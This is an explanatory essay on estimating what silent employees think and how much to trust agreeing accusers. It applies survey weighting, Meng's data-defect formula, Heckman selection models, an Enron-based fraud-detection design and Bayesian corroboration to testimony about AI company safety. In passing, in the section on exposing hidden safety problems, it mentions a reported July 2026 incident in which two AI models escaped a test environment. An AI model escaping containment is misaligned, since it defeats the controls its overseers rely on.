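Another rule, minimax regret, picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the loss compared with the best choice in hindsight. Paying for the review would leave the board $2.5 million worse off than skipping it if only 15% of the staff are critics, while skipping it would leave the board $1.5 million worse off if 55% are. Under this rule, the board should skip the review. If it can review some teams and not others, and the costs are proportional to the share of the company reviewed, reviewing three eighths of the company keeps the regret below $1 million whatever the true share of critics is.

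A board willing to assign probabilities to the values in the range could decide by average cost instead. If it considered every value from 15% to 55% equally likely, skipping the review would cost $3.5 million on average, and the board would skip it. Manski doesn't claim that any of these rules gives the one right answer when different values in the range favor different choices.

Now suppose the board accepts the half-to-twice assumption, which narrows the range to 20% to 35%. Skipping the review would then cost at most $3.5 million, less than the review itself, so every rule leads the board to skip it. The choice is easy only because the board has assumed that the 400 people who didn't answer are at most twice as critical as those who did. If 280 of them are critics who were afraid to answer, the true share is 43%, and the review would have saved the board $300,000.

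## Statistical corrections for self-selection and what they require

The board in the last example could narrow its range only by assuming something about the 400 people who hadn't answered. Statistical corrections for self-selection also need assumptions about people who haven't spoken, but they tie those assumptions to data, such as each team's size or what happened when speaking became easier.

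### Weighting the speakers to match the staff

The most common correction is weighting. The analyst needs to know each speaker's team, seniority and tenure, and how many employees share that combination. The analyst then weights each speaker by the number of employees with that combination divided by the number of them who spoke.

Suppose the invented company's safety team has 100 people, 65 of them critics, and the other 900 employees include 135 critics. Twenty people speak from the safety team and 20 from the rest. If critics speak no more readily than their teammates, about 13 of the safety speakers and 3 of the others will be critics. That makes 40% of the speakers, though critics are only 20% of the staff. Each safety speaker stands for 5 employees and each of the others for 45, so the weighted count is

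13 × 5 + 3 × 45 = 200 critics,

which is exactly right. It is also fragile, because one critic fewer among the 20 speakers from outside the safety team would lower the count to 155. With weights this uneven, 40 speakers are worth about 24 equally weighted ones.

Weighting by team fails when critics are more likely to speak than their teammates. Suppose they are nearly five times as likely, so that 18 of the 20 speakers from the safety team and 9 of the 20 from other teams are critics. Critics then make up 68% of speakers, and weighting lowers the figure to 50%, still far above the true 20%. The remaining error comes from critics speaking more often than their teammates, because weighting corrects only for the safety team's overrepresentation among speakers.

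*Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) was able to check how much bias remains after weighting. Statistics Norway had surveyed a random sample of adults about work during the first COVID-19 lockdown, and government records covered both those who answered and those who didn't. The two groups had substantially different jobs and earnings histories, and adjusting for a rich set of background characteristics did little to close the gap. Some widely used weighting methods made the bias worse, which can happen when two errors offset each other and weighting removes only one. If safety staff at the invented company rarely spoke because their team was small and easy to identify, while critics everywhere spoke more readily than others, weighting would remove the first error and leave nothing to offset the second.

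Weighting may not be possible when few employees speak. Three teams, three levels of seniority and three bands of tenure make 27 groups, so 14 speakers would leave at least 13 groups with nobody to weight. It may also be impossible to assign an anonymous source to a group, because the details needed to do so would identify the person.

### How much a small bias costs

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out exactly how much damage self-selection does to a simple average. If f is the fraction of the population heard, then

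error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of opinion in the whole population, and ρ is the correlation between holding an opinion and being heard. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any sample as long as people answer truthfully.

In the running example, critics are 71% of the 14 speakers but only 20% of the 1,000 employees, so the error is 51 percentage points. The spread is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, and because 1.4% of the staff spoke, the middle term is about 8.4. The correlation must therefore be about 0.15. This is stronger than it sounds, because with so few speakers the correlation couldn't exceed 0.24 even if all 14 were critics.

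Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally accurate answer:

effective sample size ≈ f/(1 − f) ÷ ρ².

For the 14 speakers this comes to about 0.6, less than one person. A single employee picked by lot would give an estimate of either 0% or 100%, which seems useless. But four times out of five that employee wouldn't be a critic, and the estimate of 0% would be only 20 points off. The typical error, calculated as the square root of the average squared error, is 40 points, compared with 51 for the speakers. (This applies to someone who takes the speakers' 71% at face value, without correcting for the selection ratio.)

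At a company ten times as large, with the same speaking rates, 140 people would speak and the effective sample size would still be 0.6. But the usual margin of error would shrink from 24 points to 8, so an analyst who ignored self-selection would become more confident in the same wrong estimate. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox. Hearing from a large share of the staff does reduce the error. If 500 of the 1,000 employees spoke and the correlation were still 0.15, the error would be 6 points, about what a random sample of 43 would give.

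A much smaller correlation can remove most of the value of a much larger sample. Meng estimated a correlation of −0.005 for reports of voting for Donald Trump in a large 2016 survey. At that level, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found a similar problem in a 2024 election survey. Relative to the error expected from chance, the survey's errors for Trump tended to be larger in states with larger samples. They exceeded ten standard deviations in states such as California and Texas but stayed within the normal range in small states such as Vermont.

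The formula can't correct for self-selection by itself, because calculating ρ requires information about the employees who didn't speak. If 833 of the 1,000 employees were critics, the correlation would be about −0.04, but the public would still hear from the same 10 critics and 4 others. Meng could calculate ρ only because the election revealed the true vote, and he suggested using past values as a guide to similar surveys. For AI companies, the nearest equivalent to the election would be a nearly complete confidential survey at a firm whose employees had also spoken publicly on the same question.

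### Vaccine surveys that missed by double digits

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) similarly checked three American surveys against official Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counts of adults who had received a first vaccine dose.

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
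|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

In April 2021, a random sample of fewer than 10 people would have been as accurate as the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses. The survey's margin of error was too small to see on a graph, and the true figure fell far outside it. Axios-Ipsos was the smallest survey, but its margins of error included the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. The CDC's own counts could have been somewhat off, so Bradley and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming those counts were 5% or 10% too high or too low.

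Crude weighting caused part of the Facebook survey's error. It didn't adjust for education, and people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, were underrepresented by nearly 20 points. But the Census survey weighted by education and race and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points. Bradley and colleagues also applied only the Facebook survey's age and gender weights to a March wave of the Axios-Ipsos poll. That poll overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey in the same period. Most of the difference therefore came from how the surveys recruited people. Ipsos recruited its panel by mail from a list of addresses and gave internet access to those who had none, while the Facebook survey invited active Facebook users.

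Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues looked at three other small or medium-sized ones, and two also missed the CDC figure. Still, the pattern recurred in India, where *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found that a survey with about 25,000 responses was less accurate than one with about 2,700.

Researchers behind the Facebook survey replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that they had designed it mainly to follow trends, and that Meng's correlation doesn't show whether a survey is suitable for that. A constant bias does cancel out of a comparison over time, so the point is fair in principle, but here the bias grew, and both large surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Bradley and colleagues noted that this could happen even if nobody's willingness to answer had changed. As vaccination came to depend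 on personal choice instead of eligibility, it may have become more closely tied to the habits that make people answer surveys. Similarly, if concern about safety at an AI company spread mainly among outspoken employees, public testimony would exaggerate the increase even if no one had become more willing to speak.

### Modeling the decision to speak

If critics speak more readily than colleagues with the same job and tenure, an analyst has to model the decision to speak as well as the opinion. The standard approach comes from the economist James Heckman, who was studying wages. Employers' records contain wages only for women who have jobs, and women may take jobs partly because they can earn more than most. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, a working paper published in its final form in 1979, treated this as a missing variable that the analyst could estimate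 and put back. Applied to employees, the model has two equations:

concern = a + b × traits + u

willingness to speak = c + d × traits + e × z + v.

Traits are things an outsider can look up, such as team and tenure, and z is something that affects willingness to speak but not concern. The term u covers everything else that affects a person's concern, and v covers everything else that affects their willingness. An employee speaks if willingness is above zero. If people who are more worried than their traits predict (high u) are also more willing to speak than their traits and z predict (high v), the speakers are more worried than the staff as a whole, even after weighting by traits.

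The analyst starts with a list of all employees, including the silent ones, and estimates each person's chance of speaking. Heckman assumed that the unmeasured influences on concern and on speaking follow bell curves. Under that assumption, the average unmeasured influence on concern among speakers is proportional to λ, a number that depends only on the chance of speaking. λ is about 2.1 when 5% of people speak, 1.4 when 20% do, and zero when everyone does. The analyst uses the speakers' answers to estimate how concern varies with λ, then estimates what average concern would be if everyone spoke and λ were zero.

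Suppose a researcher invites all the invented company's employees to give an interview on the record, and offers a randomly chosen half of them a payment, z. Of those offered nothing, 5% agree, and they average 71 on a 100-point scale of concern. Of those offered money, 20% agree, and they average 61. Because the offer was random, the two halves should be equally worried, so the 10-point drop must come from less worried people agreeing to speak. Concern falls by about 15 points for each unit that λ falls, and extrapolating to λ = 0 gives an average of about 40 for the whole staff.

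The weak point is the extrapolation from a 20% speaking rate to 100%. A straight line through the same two speaking rates would put the average at 8 instead of 40. Nothing in the interviews shows which curve is right, and the bell curve is only a convention that makes the calculation possible.

The problem is worse without z, because the chance of speaking would then depend only on traits. The model would have to use only the assumed shape of the curve to separate whether long-serving staff are more worried from whether the worried ones are more willing to speak. A poorly chosen z can also distort the results. In the experiment by Marinescu and colleagues, the appeal to help others would fail as a z because it also changed the ratings people gave. The extra payments are a better candidate, because they had no detectable effect on ratings when everyone had to write a review.

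Researchers have used this approach to estimate how common HIV is, because people who suspect they are infected may refuse a test. *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates* takes the interviewer's identity as z, since a persuasive interviewer gets more people to agree but can't change whether they have the virus. *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design* also uses gift vouchers as z. Among women who took the test, 27% had HIV, and adjusting for background characteristics raised the estimate only to 28%. Selection models gave estimates from 33% to 39%, and using vouchers alone as z gave either end of that range, depending on the assumed link between refusing a test and having the virus. There was no outside count to show which estimate was closest.

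The Norwegian survey did have such a check, and Dutz and colleagues found that several existing methods gave estimates that were either very wide or far from the truth. Larger payments brought in more people, but the newcomers differed even more from those who never answered than the original participants did. Reminder emails changed the mix of participants in the opposite direction. Dutz and colleagues concluded that some nonparticipants had seen the invitation and declined, while others had never noticed it. A model that treated these two groups separately came closer to the truth. AI companies probably also have both employees who have decided not to talk to reporters and employees whom no reporter has ever asked.

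This also complicates a cheaper method that needs no random payments. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) extrapolates from early and late respondents to people who never respond. If most late respondents missed the first email, but people who never respond are refusing, the trend from early to late respondents could shift the estimate in the wrong direction.

### OpenAI's 2024 release as a test

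Outsiders can't assign payments to a company's former employees after the fact, but they can look for an event that changed what those employees risked by speaking. An obvious candidate is OpenAI's release of former employees from their non-disparagement agreements in May 2024. The company also promised not to cancel any shares they had earned, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), so they had less to lose by criticizing it.

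The release can serve as z only if people's opinions of OpenAI did not change at the same time. They probably did change, because the release followed news of how widely the company had used the agreements. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that executives answered questions at a staff meeting after a recent series of controversies, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologized. A former employee who started criticizing OpenAI that June might have held the same view for years or formed it in May. The apology could also have improved some people's opinions.

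A comparison group of former employees who were never under the ban would help. If the scandal changed opinions, it should have changed theirs too, so any extra increase in criticism among those released would be due to the release. But *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* names only four people who were never bound, and one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and became a leading critic. People with mutual agreements, whom the release excluded according to Quartz, are no better as a comparison because they may have left on unusual terms.

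The release must also have had a real effect on whether people spoke, which is doubtful if other pressures did more to keep them quiet, as one signer argued.

Even if opinions stayed the same, the release wouldn't fit Heckman's equations well, because it made speaking safer for critics but not for admirers, whereas a payment makes everyone more willing to speak. Suppose 4 of 500 former employees criticized the company in the year before a release and 12 did in the year after. If nobody changed their mind, the share of critics who spoke tripled. It could have risen from 10% to 30% of 40 critics, or from 1% to 3% of 400, so the increase alone doesn't show how many critics there were.

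It could do so if nearly every critic spoke once released. The 12 would then be almost all the critics, and the 4 who spoke earlier would show that a third of critics speak under a ban. That assumption is implausible for former OpenAI employees, but a study of corporate fraud makes a similar one.

### Estimating hidden fraud from a scandal

The energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001 and brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large American public companies. Those companies all needed a new auditor, and reporters, investors and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) were searching among them for frauds like Enron's. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses this extra scrutiny to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden.

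They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting only misconduct that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Because the misconduct was already under way, the scrutiny couldn't have deterred it. Two assumptions then give the answer. One is that fraud had been equally common in both groups. The other is that essentially all of it came to light at the former Andersen clients. Then

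share of fraud normally detected = rate revealed at other companies ÷ rate revealed at Andersen clients.

Dyck and colleagues' best estimate was 0.33, with a 95% range of 0.24 to 0.45, so about two frauds stayed hidden for every one that became public. Dividing the known cases by this figure suggested that about 10% of large public companies were committing securities fraud in an average year. These were alleged frauds, because the cases were settled before any court ruled on intent. The share of companies rises to 41% if the definition includes misstated accounts, even leaving out simple clerical errors.

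The study assumes that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies. Enron was only one of those clients, and on eight measures from 1998 to 2000, Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the clients were more fraudulent. In 2004–2006, after the extra attention had faded, the former clients were no longer significantly more likely to be caught. If they had been worse in some way these checks missed, the study would overestimate hidden fraud.

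Errors in the other assumption would instead make the true hidden share larger than the estimate. Some fraud surely escaped notice even at former Andersen clients, and regulators probably looked harder at every company after Enron, which would narrow the gap between the groups. The estimates are also sensitive to method and data. The measure best suited to the design, fraud found by auditors, had only 21 cases. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, in an early draft (Dyck, Morse and Zingales 2014), put the detected share at one quarter and the share of companies committing fraud at one in seven.

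### What could expose hidden safety problems

A comparable shock at an AI company would have to bring intense scrutiny to some launches or teams but not others, for reasons unrelated to how careful they had been. It would also have to be a surprise, or people could tidy the records first.

Most scandals fail the first condition. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped from a test environment, outsiders had good reason to examine the company more closely. But if they found more problems there than at its rivals, they couldn't tell whether OpenAI had more problems or just more people looking. Lawsuits that force a company to hand over documents have a similar flaw, because plaintiffs sue over products they already suspect.

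Suspicion that spreads through a shared contractor would be closer to the Andersen case. Suppose an AI company has made 200 launches, and an outside contractor handled the test records for 40 of them. The contractor then gets into trouble over work for a different client, so the company has every record from those 40 launches checked again. The check finds that 12 of them (30%) had skipped a required test. Over the same period, skipped tests come to light in 16 of the other 160 launches (10%). If the 40 launches were as likely as the others to have skipped a test, and the check missed nothing, then only a third of launches with skipped tests are normally detected, and about 32 more remain undetected among the 160. With counts this small, the detected share could plausibly be from 17% to 65%.

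The company could also create the shock on purpose by having an outside assessor pick 40 launches at random and check all their records without warning. Random selection would ensure that the chosen launches were no worse than the rest, except by chance, whereas Dyck and colleagues had to argue that this was true of their sample. The records would still reveal only the problems that left a trace in them. To learn about an objection that someone raised in a meeting and nobody wrote down, the assessor would have to ask the people who were there.

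## When agreement among speakers with different motives is stronger evidence

If the assessor asks the people who were in that meeting and three describe the same objection, their agreement could be much better evidence than a single account or hardly any better, depending on why they agree.

Take the claim that the invented company skipped a required safety test, which the outsider gives a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose each of three employees would allege this with probability 30% if it were true and 10% if it were false, so that one allegation has a likelihood ratio of 3. If they form their views separately, the chance that all three allege it is 0.3³, or 2.7%, if the company skipped the test, and 0.1³, or 0.1%, if it didn't. The three allegations together have a ratio of 27:

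1/4 × 27 = 6.75, a probability of 87%.

Now suppose only one of them had any evidence and the other two are repeating that person's story. That person is a common source, meaning a person, document or rumor from which several speakers got the same claim. The other two would have repeated the story whether or not it was true, so the ratio stays at 3 and the probability is 43%.

Outsiders often don't know which situation they are in, and a small doubt makes a large difference:

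| Chance, before anyone speaks, that the three share a source | Likelihood ratio when all three agree | Probability of a skipped test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 87% |
| 1% | 15 | 79% |
| 10% | 5.0 | 55% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 45% |
| 100% | 3 | 43% |

If each speaker has a one in ten chance of making a particular false claim, three independent speakers will all make it once in 1,000 cases, while three who share a source will all make it once in ten. So even when a common source is unlikely in advance, it can be the best explanation when three people agree on something false.

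The ratio of 27 also leaves out equally well-placed employees who said nothing. If ten employees had the same access and the same chances of speaking, each of the seven silent ones would multiply the ratio by 0.7/0.9. The ratio would fall to 4.6, and the probability to 54%.

### Partly reliable witnesses

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), give a general formula for witnesses who are better than guessers but sometimes wrong. A witness reports a claim with probability p if it is true and q if it is false, where p is larger than q. Witnesses are independent if each one's report depends only on the fact it is about. Let x = q/p, which is 1 divided by the likelihood ratio, and let aᵢ be the prior probability that exactly i of the n reported claims are false. The probability that all the claims are true is then

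a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ).

When three speakers make the same claim, their reports are either all true or all false. In the example, a₀ is 0.2, a₃ is 0.8 and x is 1/3, which again gives 87%.

Employees more often report different things that fit together. One says that the company skipped the test, another that managers moved the launch forward, and a third that somebody asked for a waiver. Suppose an outsider initially puts the chance that all three claims are true at 20%, that exactly one is false at 15%, that exactly two are false at 15%, and that all three are false at 50%. After hearing the reports, the outsider should raise the chance that all three are true to 70%. If the claims were unrelated but still had a 20% chance of all being true, that chance should rise to only 53%. Bovens and Hartmann measure how well claims fit together by comparing the rise in confidence with the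 rise identical reports would have produced. By this measure, the related claims score about 0.75 and the unrelated ones 0.49.

They also describe two ways a story can fit together without deserving belief. In their murder case, one source says that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The fit means little if the three have conferred, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the rest from it.

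The second mistake is easy to make in good faith at a company. Suppose three employees see an empty slot in the testing schedule. One tells a reporter that the company skipped a test, another that managers overruled the safety team, and the third that the launch was rushed. The reporter has three matching accounts, but they all rest on the same empty slot, which might be empty because the test took place a week earlier.

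If p equals q, the witnesses are guessing, and agreement among any number of them is worthless. *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (Poston, 2021) discusses several proofs that agreement can't raise a claim's probability under certain conditions. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) describes an exception, in which two testimonies that are worthless individually can support a claim together if they agree on incidental details.

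### Matching details

Agreement on something specific is stronger evidence because people who are guessing or lying would rarely give the same answer. Suppose a leaked summary shows that the company skipped exactly one required test but doesn't name it. Two employees separately name the same test. Each has a 50% chance of knowing which test was skipped and otherwise picks one at random.

| Required tests | Probability before anyone speaks | After one employee names the test | After both name it |
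|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 20 | 5% | 52.5% | 96% |

With one speaker, the claim that was less plausible at the start remains less plausible than the other, but with two speakers it becomes more plausible. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter in Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology*, discusses this pattern as "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. The pattern also arises in legal proof, where the paper *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) recommends weighing two witnesses' unusual stories together, since two liars would rarely invent the same one.

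Agreement also makes each speaker more believable. With 20 tests, the chance that the first employee knew the answer rises from 50% to 91% once the second has named the same test. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning, gives an example with three equally reliable witnesses, two of whom say "white" and one "black". Given all three reports, the probability that a witness really saw what they reported is 83% for each of the two who agree and 76% for the third.

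Copying also produces matching details. If both employees heard the name of the test in the same chat group, the second one's mention of it adds no evidence, however odd the name. Before giving a match much weight, an outsider therefore has to find out whether the speakers could have been in contact. Shared mistakes help with this. If two accounts give the same wrong date for a meeting, one probably comes from the other, or both come from the same document.

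### What different motives add

People who have never spoken to one another can agree on something false because they share a reason to believe it or say it. Suppose an employee has a one in six chance of holding a grudge over a cut in bonuses. An employee with the grudge would allege that a test was skipped 80% of the time if it was and 50% of the time if it wasn't. Without the grudge, the figures are 20% and 2%. Averaging the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, gives the earlier 30% and 10%, so one allegation from an employee whose feelings are unknown still has a ratio of 3.

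If the three employees' grudges are unrelated, the combined ratio is 27, as before. But if the cut hit all three alike, so that either all hold the grudge or none does, the ratio is only 4.4 and the probability of a skipped test is 52%. This can happen even if they share no source, and each might be sure of having reached the conclusion alone.

A shared ideology or financial interest can lead employees to agree with each other even when nobody is lying. Employees who already think that AI companies are reckless may each read an ambiguous schedule as proof of haste, while colleagues with valuable shares may each read it as proof of efficiency.

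An angry former employee and a manager who profits from a product launch are unlikely to share a motive for making the same false claim, because a story that helps one would hurt the other. If they agree, a shared grievance is a poor explanation, though both could still be honestly mistaken.

The economics paper *A model of expertise* (2001) has a strict version of this result. A decision maker consults two experts in turn, each of whom wants to push the decision in a particular direction. Consulting the second expert always helps if their biases are opposed and never helps if they are biased the same way. When the biases are opposed, letting the experts rebut each other can bring out everything they know. But in the model both experts know all the facts, so a second one with the same bias has nothing to add. Employees usually know only some of the facts, so a second critic with the same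 grievance is worth hearing if she saw something the first one didn't.

### Statements against interest

People have little reason to make up a claim that would hurt them if others believed it. Suppose the executive who approved the launch admits that the company skipped the test. Such admissions are rare, so the chance of one might be 2% if the company did skip the test and 0.05% if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is then 40, which raises the probability that the company skipped the test from 20% to 91%. This one admission is stronger evidence than the statements of the three independent critics.

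About a fifth to a third of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had taken part in the wrongdoing they exposed. Their involvement usually makes them more credible, but they may also want to shift the blame to a superior. An outsider has to know the speaker's actual interest. A sales executive who calls the company's AI frighteningly powerful, for example, may be advertising it.

Speaking out can be against a person's interest even when what they say isn't. In Beri and Baker's sample, 57–67% of whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. Careers suffered for 43–57% of them, while 17–30% benefited professionally. Erin Brockovich, an outsider who exposed the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, received $2.5 million from the settlement.

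Accepting a serious loss to speak out is good evidence that someone means what they say. It is weaker evidence that they are right, because a sincere person who has misread a document will accept the same loss as one who has read it correctly.

### Mixed motives in practice

Ignoring every speaker with a grudge would discard many true reports. Between 33% and 63% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied had a grudge, with the evidence unclear in nine cases. Between 7% and 37% had purely moral motives. Only Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's fraud, might have acted for money alone.

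The wrongdoing can itself cause a grudge. An employee who objects to a skipped test and then loses a promotion will resent the company, and the company can truthfully call that employee resentful.

Still, a grudge should lower an outsider's confidence in a claim if grudges are more common among false accusers than among true ones. Suppose that a third of people with true claims have a grudge, and two thirds of people with false ones. Learning that a speaker has a grudge then halves the odds that the claim is true, so its probability falls from 75% to 60%. To judge motives, Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case, because whistleblowers have an incentive to describe themselves as altruistic. But their sample includes only successful whistleblowers, so it can't be used to estimate how common grudges are among false accusers.

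### Different motives without separate access

Opposed motives don't help if the speakers had no separate access to the facts. Suppose a former employee, an investor in a rival and a loyal manager all read the same leaked memo, whose writer states that the company skipped the test. Their agreement is excellent evidence that they reported the memo accurately, since at least one of them would have gained by pointing out a misquotation. But if the memo's writer was mistaken, all three are too, so their agreement is no stronger evidence that the company skipped the test than the memo alone.

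Bovens and Hartmann showed that one source heard twice can be stronger evidence than two separate sources that agree. Their result depends on the assumption that an unreliable source answers at random, choosing afresh each time. Suppose a source has a 20% chance of being perfectly reliable and otherwise alleges a problem at random, one time in five. Two such sources that each allege the problem once have a combined likelihood ratio of 5.1, while one source that alleges it twice has a ratio of 7.25, because a random source would seldom allege the problem twice.

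People aren't usually unreliable in this way. An employee who is wrong about a test on Monday will tell the same story on Friday, so the second telling adds nothing and the ratio is 2.25. Claveau (2013) found that variety regains its advantage when unreliable sources are systematically biased instead of random. He also found that when independence is a matter of degree, more independence doesn't always mean stronger support. Claveau and Grenier found further exceptions in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*. For employees telling a fixed story, preferring separate sources is a sound working rule, though it isn't guaranteed to hold in every case.

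### When unanimity lowers confidence

Beyond a certain point, more agreement can be bad news. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, studied police line-ups, where witnesses try to pick out a culprit from a row of people. Drawing on earlier experiments, they assumed that a witness picks the suspect 52% of the time if he is guilty and about 13% of the time if he is innocent. They then supposed that 1% of line-ups have a hidden fault, such as a suspect who stands out, which leads each witness to pick him 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. If half of all suspects are guilty, the results are as follows:

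| Witnesses, all of whom pick the suspect | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 59% |

Ten witnesses at a fair line-up would almost never all pick the suspect, even if he is guilty. When all ten do, the most likely explanation is that the line-up was faulty, and a faulty line-up provides no evidence about guilt. With the same inputs, the probability of guilt is about 82% when nine of the ten pick him, much higher than when all ten do. Gunn and colleagues compare this to a rule in ancient Jewish law that required a court of 23 judges to acquit if it voted unanimously for a death sentence.

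Their calculation assumes that the fault affects every witness or none, and that it makes the witnesses useless. In a similar example about the origin of a Roman pot, they note that if the fault only made the tests less accurate, confidence would first drop and then rise again as results accumulated.

Public testimony about a company rarely fits this model, because the model requires everyone asked to agree. Ten critics who volunteer from a staff of 1,000 aren't unanimous, since the other 990 have said nothing. The model fits better when an investigator interviews a fixed group, such as all ten people at a launch meeting. If all ten give the same account in nearly the same words, a lawyer may have prepared them or the investigator may have asked a leading question, so small disagreements would be reassuring. Similarly, if a manager asked employees for praise, ten glowing posts are no stronger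 evidence than one.

### Accusers who think about one another

The discussion so far assumes that employees decide whether to speak without considering whether others will. Real employees do consider it, and two economic models describe what happens when they do.

*Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models an employer who has two chances to break the law, each observed by a different employee. The two employees then decide simultaneously whether to accuse the employer. An accuser suffers retaliation if the employer escapes conviction, and some employees privately want the employer convicted or acquitted regardless of whether the employer broke the law.

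A judge who pools the accusations asks only whether the employer committed at least one offense. If two offenses each have an independent 80% chance of having happened, the chance of at least one is 96%. A judge who requires 90% certainty would convict on the pooled figure but acquit if each charge had to meet the standard alone.

Pooling seems sensible, but Pei and Strulovici show that it can backfire when punishment is severe. The steps are:

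1. With severe punishment, the judge convicts only if both employees accuse. If one accusation could be enough, two would make conviction certain, and the employer would never risk an offense. The judge would then have no reason to believe any accusation.
2. The employer therefore commits at most one offense, to avoid creating two witnesses.
3. An employee who sees an offense realizes that the other employee probably saw nothing and may stay silent. Accusing the employer alone would bring retaliation, so this employee hesitates.
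4. An employee who saw nothing thinks it more likely that the other one did see an offense. If this employee has a grudge, a false accusation looks safer.

True witnesses become less willing to accuse and false ones more willing, until their reports carry almost no information. Adding witnesses makes the reports less informative even when the judge considers them all together. If the judge considers each charge separately, an accuser doesn't need a second one, and severe punishment makes the reports highly informative. Milder punishment can also help, because one accusation may then be enough.

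The model assumes that an accuser whom nobody believes will face retaliation, which is realistic for employees who criticize a company. Its other assumptions fit less well. Several people usually know about a skipped test, so an employee who knows can expect that colleagues do too. Companies probably don't limit themselves to one shortcut at a time for fear of a second accuser, and public criticism seldom leads to a single, ruinous verdict. The model better describes an executive who mistreats subordinates one by one and would be fired if two of them complained.

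Judging claims separately is still good practice because several allegations together can make it likely that something is wrong, even when each one is probably false. If a company faces five unrelated allegations and each has a 30% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is true is 83%. If all five came from one rumor, it would be unsafe to conclude even that something is wrong.

Lee and Suen reach a more encouraging result in *Credibility of Crime Allegations* (2018). They study sexual misconduct, where an offender often has several victims. In their model, a guilty person harms someone in each of two periods with probability p, while an innocent person meets a potential false accuser with probability q. True and false accusers lose the same amount by coming forward and gain the same from an arrest, so willingness to accept that loss doesn't distinguish them. The only difference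 is that p is larger than q, so a true victim has more reason to expect that someone else can back up the story.

The authorities make an arrest only after two accusations, so accusers have a reason to wait for someone else to go first. But going first may encourage another person to come forward. This possibility matters more to true victims because they are more likely to have a fellow victim. In an example where p is 30% and q is 10%, about 22% of true victims report at once, compared with 8% of potential false accusers.

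| Reports | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| One prompt report, with no other so far | 7.2 |
| A prompt report, then a delayed one | 20.5 |
| Two prompt reports | 24.8 |
| Two reports, if everyone always reported at once | 9 |

The delayed report is weaker evidence because false accusers are more likely to wait until someone else has spoken. For the same reason, Lee and Suen warn about systems that hold an allegation in confidence until a second person accuses the same individual. These systems spare victims from having to go first, but two reports made through them are less credible than two made openly.

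For employees, the advantage depends on whether p is larger than q. It probably is if the company habitually skips tests, since each skipped test creates new witnesses, while false claims come from isolated misunderstandings. If a rumor or a widely shared grievance could produce many false claims, q may be as large as p, and the advantage disappears. The penalty for delay also fits employees poorly, because someone who waits two years may have been waiting for a contract to expire or for shares to become safe to sell, as many former OpenAI employees had reason to do before 2024.

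### Counting routes instead of voices

An outsider can put these results to use with a list of speakers and some patience.

1. Split the testimony into single event claims and prevalence claims.
2. For each claim, ask how every speaker knows it. Follow the answers back to someone who saw the event or to a record from the time.
3. Write down what each speaker could have seen, and what they would gain or lose if people believed them.
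4. Treat speakers who lead back to the same observation as one route, and count the routes.
5. Look for people with the same access who deny the claim or have said nothing.

Suppose five people say that the invented company skipped the test:

| Speaker | How they know | Motive | Separate route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who resigned | Saw a blank entry in the release checklist | Resents a missed promotion | Yes |
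| Former teammate | Heard it from the engineer | Loyal to the engineer | No |
| Anonymous source in a newspaper | Unknown | Unknown | Not until the reporter says more |
| Contractor who runs the test computers | Found no trace of the test in the computer logs | Wants to keep the company as a client | Yes |
| Investor in a rival company | Read the newspaper story | Profits if the company suffers | No |

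Counting five voices separately, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would multiply the odds by 243 and give a probability of 98%. Counting them as two routes multiplies the odds by only 9 and gives 69%. But the contractor is speaking against their own interest and deserves a higher ratio. If that ratio is 10, the probability rises to 88%.

The anonymous source might be the engineer. A reporter could confirm, without naming anyone, that the source is a different person and say whether they saw the checklist, the logs or something else.

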